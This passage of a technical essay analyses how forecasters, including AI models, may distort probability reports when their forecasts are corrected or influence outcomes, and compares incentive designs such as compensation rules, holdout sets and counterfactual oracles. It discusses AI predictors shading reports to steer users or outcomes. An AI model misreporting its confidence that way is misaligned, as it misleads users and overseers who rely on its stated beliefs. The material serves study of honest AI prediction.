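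Selection and delegation resemble an override more than a rescaling, because the user either relies on the report or doesn't. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* studies a setup closer to averaging. Its models normally forecast without seeing the market or crowd forecast that the system will combine with theirs. When the researchers showed them that forecast, the Brier score improvement available from combining the two fell from 0.00153 to 0.00072.

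A model that strategically exaggerated its disagreement with the market by a fixed proportion would not have caused this fall, because the best combination would have given the model less weight and recovered the same improvement. A fixed lean toward the market, as in Shi and colleagues' model, would not have caused it either. The loss suggests that the models gave up some of their independent information once they saw another answer. A strategic predictor that wanted the combined forecast to be accurate would have had good reason to preserve that information.

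Researchers could test for pre-distortion directly with little more than these studies already used. They could tell a model that an event has an 80% chance and ask for a forecast under three sets of instructions. The first would mention no correction. The second would announce the correction factor √3 but score the raw report, and the third would announce it and score the corrected forecast. A model that maximized its expected score would answer 80%, 80% and 69%. An answer of 69% in the second case would mean that the model had either put the accuracy of the user's corrected forecast ahead of its own score or mistaken which number was scored.

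Real forecasts would be a harder test, because the model must form its own estimate and may not be able to separate it from its tendency to hedge. A model that can add 0.12 to a number on request may be unable to tell how far its election forecast is from what it believes. Alur and colleagues tried to reduce hedging by changing the instructions and found this largely ineffective, so they turned to a statistical correction.

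## Which arrangements keep honest reporting optimal?

Whoever runs a forecasting system decides which number to score, how to correct it, what data to fit the correction to, and who reads the result. Each choice can keep honest reporting optimal, but only under certain conditions.

### Scoring the raw report

If the predictor's reward depends only on a proper score of its raw report, honest reporting is optimal however the report is later corrected. In practice, the corrected forecast can easily affect the reward too. For example, a manager may pay a bonus for final accuracy, or a firm may sell more when the user sees a higher number.

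The resulting distortion is easy to calculate. Suppose a predictor gains s if the corrected forecast rises from 0% to 100%, and proportionally less for smaller rises. The correction has slope β, so each point added to the raw report adds β points to the corrected forecast. The Brier penalty has weight K. Leaving out terms that the predictor can't affect, its expected payoff is

sβr − K(r − p)²

A small increase in r earns sβ per unit and costs 2K(r − p) per unit. The two are equal when

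r − p = sβ/(2K)

With s = 2, β = 1 and K = 100, the predictor reports 0.01, or one percentage point, more than it believes.

| Slope β | Weight K | Shift in raw report | Shift in corrected forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 point | 1 point |
| 1 | 400 | 0.25 points | 0.25 points |
| 0.5 | 100 | 0.5 points | 0.25 points |
| 1.73 | 100 | 1.7 points | 3 points |

The last row approximates the effect of Platt scaling with factor √3 on forecasts near 50%. Because the shift also passes through the correction, the last column depends on the square of the slope. Halving the slope therefore protects the user as much as quadrupling K.

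A larger K makes the predictor's pay riskier. With K = 100 and a belief of 80%, an honest predictor loses 4 if the event happens and 64 if it doesn't. With K = 400, the losses are 16 and 256. A risk-averse predictor can narrow the gap between the two losses by reporting a number closer to 50%, so a large K can itself distort reports.

A correction rule with a lower slope narrows the spread of the corrected forecasts. A user who knows the rule can widen the spread again, but if the predictor's gain depends on what she finally believes, this restores the original slope and distortion. Frankel and Kartik's formula for manipulated reports has the same form, with s/(2K) in place of mγ, which is why the head office in their model has to commit to underusing its data. A lower slope also helps only if the predictor loses something by shifting its raw report. Otherwise, it will shift its report further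 to get the corrected number it wants.

### Paying for the stake

If the user knows how much the predictor gains from her decision, she can subtract that amount from its pay. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, calls this a compensation rule. Suppose the firm that forecasts late deliveries earns $500 whenever the purchasing manager orders a backup. She pays it a fixed fee minus a Brier penalty, and deducts $500 whenever she orders. The profit and the deduction cancel, so only the Brier penalty depends on the firm's report. Boutilier proves that every proper compensation rule is a proper score minus the predictor's gain from the decision.

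The manager can keep her decision rule private, as long as she promises to deduct whatever the firm gains from her decision and the firm can check what she decided. She also has to pay enough for the firm to take part, because a firm that expects her to order a backup anyway would rather stay silent and keep the $500 unless the fee makes up for losing it.

She may not know the stake exactly. If she knows only that the profit is between $450 and $550, and deducts $450, the firm could still gain up to $100 from each order. A late delivery costs her $4,000 and a backup costs $3,000, so she orders a backup when the forecast is at least 75%. If the Brier penalty has a weight of $10,000, shifting a report by d costs the firm $10,000 × d² on average. To gain $100, the firm will shift its report by up to 10 points, so it reports 75% whenever its belief is between 65% and 75%.

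The manager loses at most $400 on such an order, because waiting at 65% would have cost her $2,600 on average. Boutilier derives general limits on such losses. The incentive to misreport is strongest near the points where the user switches decisions, and there the user is nearly indifferent between the two decisions.

Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, keep the stake and move the threshold. They study an agent whose report both earns a proper score and decides whether the agent receives approval, as when an AI system states its confidence before acting. The user should raise her threshold to the report at which a borderline agent's expected penalty for exaggerating equals the value of approval. In the example, with a remaining gain of $100, that report is 85%. A firm that believes the probability is 74% won't report 85%, because its expected penalty would be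 $121, but a firm that believes it is 76% will, because its expected penalty would be only $81.

The manager then orders in exactly the cases where she should, even though every firm with a belief between 75% and 85% reports 85%. A correction that turned 85% into 75% would have the same effect as the higher threshold. This works for any strictly proper score and any distribution of beliefs, but only if the firm's gain from an order is small enough. Here the limit is $625, because if an order is worth more than that, a borderline firm would come out ahead even if it had to report 100% to get it.

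Lovén and Tarkoma also show that the user creates this conflict. An approval rule that was linear in the report would leave a simple, predictable distortion, but it couldn't separate good cases from bad ones. If the gain is within the limit, deducting the value of approval makes the reports honest but doesn't improve any decision. Honest reports are still useful if an auditor or a colleague will read them uncorrected.

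### Letting the user apply the distortion

A user who can predict how a predictor will distort its report can make honesty optimal by building the distortion into the correction. Suppose a predictor with belief p reports ρ(p) under correction g, so the user ends up with g(ρ(p)). The user instead announces g(ρ(·)) as the correction and asks the predictor to report its belief. An honest report of p gives the same result as before. A false report of p′ gives g(ρ(p′)), which the predictor could have obtained under the old correction by reporting ρ(p′). Since ρ(p) was already a best report under that correction, no false report is better than an honest one.

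Economists call this argument the revelation principle. *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle* (Whitmeyer, 2026) describes it as replacing any game the designer could think of with one in which people report their private information.

Suppose a predictor wants the user to see its belief and knows that a program applies the factor √3. If it believes 80%, it reports 69% under ρ, and the program's g turns this back into 80%. Together, ρ and g leave every number unchanged, so the honest version of this arrangement is to switch the program off and have the predictor report its belief directly.

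The revelation principle makes the report honest, but it doesn't improve the result. If the firm wants the manager to see a number 10 points above its belief, the combined rule adds the 10 points, so the firm honestly reports 70% and the manager still sees 80%.

The user must also commit to the rule before she sees the report. *Coarse Screening* (2026), which models a seller who investigates a buyer's claims, says in a footnote that the principle applies because the seller commits to the mechanism before observing the buyer's report. Suppose the manager promises to treat each report as 10 points higher, up to a maximum of 90%. A firm with a 10-point bias then has no reason to lie. If the firm's beliefs are spread evenly, the manager's average squared error is about 0.009, compared with 0.031 under cheap talk, where she can't make promises. But once she reads an honest report of 60%, she would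 rather act on 60% than on 70%. If the firm expects her to take its report at face value, it will report 70%.

She also has to know ρ. If the firm's bias is really 5 points, the rule that adds 10 leads it to report 5 points less than it believes. For an AI system, ρ depends on how it was trained. A model trained on its raw reports may not respond to the correction at all, in which case ρ(p) = p and the combined rule is the same as the original correction. Switching the program off would then remove a correction that may have been useful.

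The argument also assumes that the predictor can freely make any report. *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (2021) notes that when some people can't make some reports, the best rule may not be one that makes honest reporting optimal.

The argument can also fail when misreporting is costly. With b = 0.1 and k = 0.5, the department that forecasts project costs reported $2.2 million for a $2.0 million project, and the finance office subtracted $0.2 million. The combined rule would accept an honest $2.0 million unchanged, but the department would then report about $2.07 million, because the first small exaggeration costs almost nothing. Under the old rule, it was already exaggerating by $0.2 million, so exaggerating further was costly. *Score-based mechanisms* (2024) shows that Roger Myerson's broader 1982 version of the principle still applies when misreporting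 is costly. In that version, people report honestly to the designer and then follow instructions. The department would privately report $2.0 million, and the finance office would tell it to write $2.2 million on the form.

With several predictors, honesty may be only one of several equilibria. In Whitmeyer's example, two people each know a private fact, and each does badly if one lies while the other tells the truth, so both telling the truth and both lying are equilibria. The designer can eliminate the lying equilibrium by offering an extra message that is always better than lying but worse than honesty once nobody lies. A form that asks only for the private fact can't include such a message. Whitmeyer proves that the revelation principle holds in every setting only if the designer assumes people will play the equilibrium she prefers.

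Suitable payments can make honest reporting the only equilibrium, but Whitmeyer's proof requires people's private information to be independent and each person's payoff to depend only on their own information. Both conditions usually fail when people forecast the same event.

### Freezing the correction

Even if the score uses the raw report, refitting can give a predictor a reason to distort. Suppose a firm has no stake in its forecasts this year but will start selling backup orders next year, when the statistician will correct its forecasts by this year's average error. Understating every forecast by a point this year then adds a point to each corrected forecast next year. If the firm makes the same number of forecasts in both years, with s = 2 and K = 100, it does best to understate each of this year's forecasts by one point.

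If the statistician pools the firm's record with those of 49 similar predictors, the firm's reports have a fiftieth of the influence on the correction, and its optimal distortion falls to 0.02 points. If she freezes the correction before this year's reports arrive, the optimal distortion is zero.

However, freezing and pooling also remove a deterrent. If the correction depends only on a firm's own record, a firm with the same stake in both years loses as much next year as it gains by overstating this year. Under a frozen correction it keeps the gain, so it overstates by one point.

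Pooling works badly if the predictors differ. Suppose half of them hedge, so that events they report at 70% happen 81% of the time, and the other half are calibrated. The pooled correction turns 70% into 75.5%, which is 5.5 points too low for the hedgers and 5.5 points too high for the rest. If all 50 predictors are copies of one AI model, pooling offers no protection, because a change in training shifts all their reports together.

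A frozen correction also gives a predictor time to learn it. In an example from Zrnic and colleagues, spammers can design their emails around a filter that stays the same for months. If the company retrains the filter every few hours and the spammers adapt only weekly, the spammers have to plan for filters that don't exist yet. Freezing therefore needs to be combined with scoring the raw report, so that a predictor that learns the correction gains nothing by cancelling it.

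### Fitting on cases the forecast did not touch

Freezing the correction rule stops new reports from changing it, but the data used to fit it may already be misleading if earlier forecasts influenced the outcomes. Hospitals face this problem when they update patients' risk scores. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) discusses a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy condition involving high blood pressure. Doctors give aspirin to women with high scores, which lowers their risk. A statistician who refits the score to these women's outcomes will underestimate the danger of their risk factors, and the new score may lead doctors to withhold the aspirin.

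A score that has stopped changing under repeated refitting can still be a poor guide. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues describe a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with full treatment. Doctors might respond to a score of 30% with a moderate treatment that makes the risk exactly 30%. The score is accurate, but it doesn't show how much the patient needs treatment.

One solution is a holdout set, a randomly chosen group of patients for whom nobody calculates a score. Doctors treat them according to ordinary good practice, and the statistician fits the next version of the score to these patients' outcomes. Patients who received a score but no treatment are not an adequate substitute, because their doctors may have left them untreated for reasons related to their risk.

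Patients in the holdout set may receive worse care, but if the set is too small, the next score will be less accurate for everyone else. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the total loss from these two effects can grow as slowly as N^(2/3) for a population of N. At that rate, a population eight times as large has four times the total loss and half the loss per patient. They argue that using a holdout set is better than leaving the score alone or refitting it on treated patients, since either can leave a lasting error that affects the whole population.

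How often to refit the correction depends on drift, meaning changes over time in the population or in how risk factors relate to outcomes. For AI forecasts, replacing the model can cause sudden drift. A correction fitted to one model's hedging may worsen the next model's forecasts, as the factor √3 did with GPT-5.1. The statistician should refit when the model changes as well as at regular intervals.

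Developers can freeze the predictor's own training data in a similar way. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose training a predictor only on a fixed dataset. Developers must not reward the predictor, or choose between versions of it, based on what happens after people use its forecasts. They can use those outcomes only as data for a later training run. The aim is a predictor with no incentive to influence outcomes through its forecasts.

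Bengio and colleagues prove a limit on the chance that such training produces a predictor that causes serious harm through many coordinated errors. The limit is low only if these harmful predictors are rare among equally accurate ones and the training doesn't happen to favour them. They argue that both conditions are plausible, but the proof assumes them. It also doesn't cover ordinary mistakes or a dataset designed to mislead.

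### Scoring forecasts that nobody reads

A holdout set protects the data used for refitting, but a predictor that earns its score from published forecasts can still gain by influencing events. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) removes this incentive by scoring only the forecasts that nobody reads. In this design, called a counterfactual oracle, a random process occasionally hides the forecast from everyone, and an automatic system scores it once the outcome is known. In all other cases, the predictor receives zero reward and shuts down before people see its answer.

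Let E be the event that the system hides the forecast, and ε its probability. If the predictor reports r and the outcome is y, its expected reward is

ε · (expected score of r against y, given E)

When E happens, nobody can react to r, so the probability of each outcome given E is the same for every r. The constant ε doesn't affect which report is best. The predictor is therefore scored by an ordinary proper scoring rule on an event it can't influence, so its best report is the probability of the outcome given E.

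In the petrol example, the probability of a shortage was 0.2 + 0.5q after a published forecast of q. Suppose this probability is 20% when the newspaper publishes nothing, so the best hidden forecast is 20%. Under ordinary scoring, the predictor would have reported 0% to make a shortage less likely. Scoring only hidden, uncorrected reports removes that incentive, as well as any incentive to offset a downstream correction.

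However, 20% is the probability of a shortage in a week when the newspaper publishes no forecast. Publishing that figure raises the probability to 30%. Heitzig objects to counterfactual questions because a person who has read the answer is no longer in the situation it describes.

In a small experiment, Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the prediction, the companies earned between 0 and 25. If people saw it, a company earned 70% of what it would have earned otherwise, plus 60% of the predicted profit. The network's error on hidden predictions fell to zero, but its error on published ones did not. When it correctly predicted that a company would earn 6 if the prediction stayed hidden, publishing that prediction raised the profit to 7.8.

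A downstream correction can close this gap. Multiplying the forecast of 6 by 1.75 would give 10.5, and a company with a published forecast of 10.5 earns 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5. A statistician could find this factor by refitting repeatedly. She would publish 7.8 and see a profit of 8.88, then publish 8.88 and see 9.53, and so on toward 10.5. The process converges because the predictor keeps reporting 6, which is still its best answer for the hidden case.

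Rewards are rare, which slows learning. If the system hides 1% of forecasts, a predictor needs about 100,000 forecasts to receive 1,000 scores. It also becomes much more sensitive to outside stakes, which apply to the other 99%. Combining this with the earlier formula gives a distortion of

(1 − ε)sβ / (2εK)

With s = 2, β = 1, K = 100 and ε = 0.01, the distortion is 0.99, so the predictor would give the highest or lowest permitted report for almost any belief. K would have to be 9,900 to bring the distortion back to 0.01. Armstrong and O'Rourke avoid the problem by assuming that the predictor cares only about its reward, which is zero whenever people read the forecast.

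The automatic system must be able to measure the outcome without help from the forecast's readers. If the question is whether a medical treatment will work, somebody has to test the treatment even when the system hides the forecast. The arrangement also requires that nobody ask a second predictor the same question. If the first predictor expects people to do so, its answer will allow for the effect of the second forecast.

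Instead of hiding some forecasts, one could ask the predictor what would happen if nobody read its answer. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests questions of this kind, but warns that any probability may look valid if the imagined situation contradicts the training data. Hiding some forecasts provides real outcomes to check such answers against.

Bengio and colleagues instead ask the predictor how probable the outcome would be after each forecast that could be published. For the petrol example, an honest predictor would answer 20% for a published 0%, 30% for a published 20%, and 40% for a published 40%. A separate program, which people can inspect, then chooses 40% because publishing that forecast leads to a probability of 40%. The program can account for a downstream correction when it searches for a match. If several forecasts match, as with the bank run, it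 needs a rule for choosing between them. Heitzig points out that nobody can directly check the answers for the unpublished forecasts, because people only observe what happens after the published one.

### Comparing the arrangements

The table also includes the main arrangements from earlier sections. "Yes" means that honesty is a best choice for a predictor if its rivals are honest, the conditions under "Needs" hold, and it has no stake beyond those the arrangement is built to handle. Hudson's zero-sum scores and choosing actions partly at random both require the predictor to forecast the result of each action.

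| Arrangement | Debiasing | Averaging | Override | Performative effects | Needs | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score the raw report | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | A proper score | Outside stakes |
| Deduct the stake from the pay | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Knowledge of the stake | Errors in estimating it |
| Let the user apply the distortion | Yes | Yes, but dishonest equilibria may exist | Only under a fixed rule | Honest report, but the published number may stay wrong | Commitment, knowledge of the predictor's response, free choice of report | Any bias the old rule let through |
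| Freeze the correction and fit it on untouched cases | Yes, with raw scoring | Yes, with raw scoring and frozen weights | No added protection | Protects the correction, not the report | A holdout group | Drift, cost to the holdout group |
| Score only unread forecasts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for a world without the forecast | Real erasures, automatic scoring | Rare rewards, outside stakes |
| Commit to underusing reports | Less distortion if misreporting is costly | Can increase exaggeration | Less distortion if misreporting is costly | Less distortion with raw scoring | Commitment | Some distortion, lost information |
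| Take the median | No | Yes | No | No | Single-peaked preferences that don't depend on others' information | Lost information |
| Keep the correction secret | Only if the predictor expects no change on average | Same | Same | No | A predictor that can't guess the rule | Consistent biases |
| Choose actions partly at random | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the user records the final probabilities | Yes | Some chance for every action | The cost of choosing worse actions |
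| Zero-sum scores for rivals | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Rivals with the same information | Corrections that favour a worse action |
| Score only the inaccuracy | Yes, for the number it scores | Yes, for the number it scores | Yes, for the number it scores | Yes, if an accurate forecast exists | Several outcomes for each forecast | One-off events, choice between accurate forecasts |
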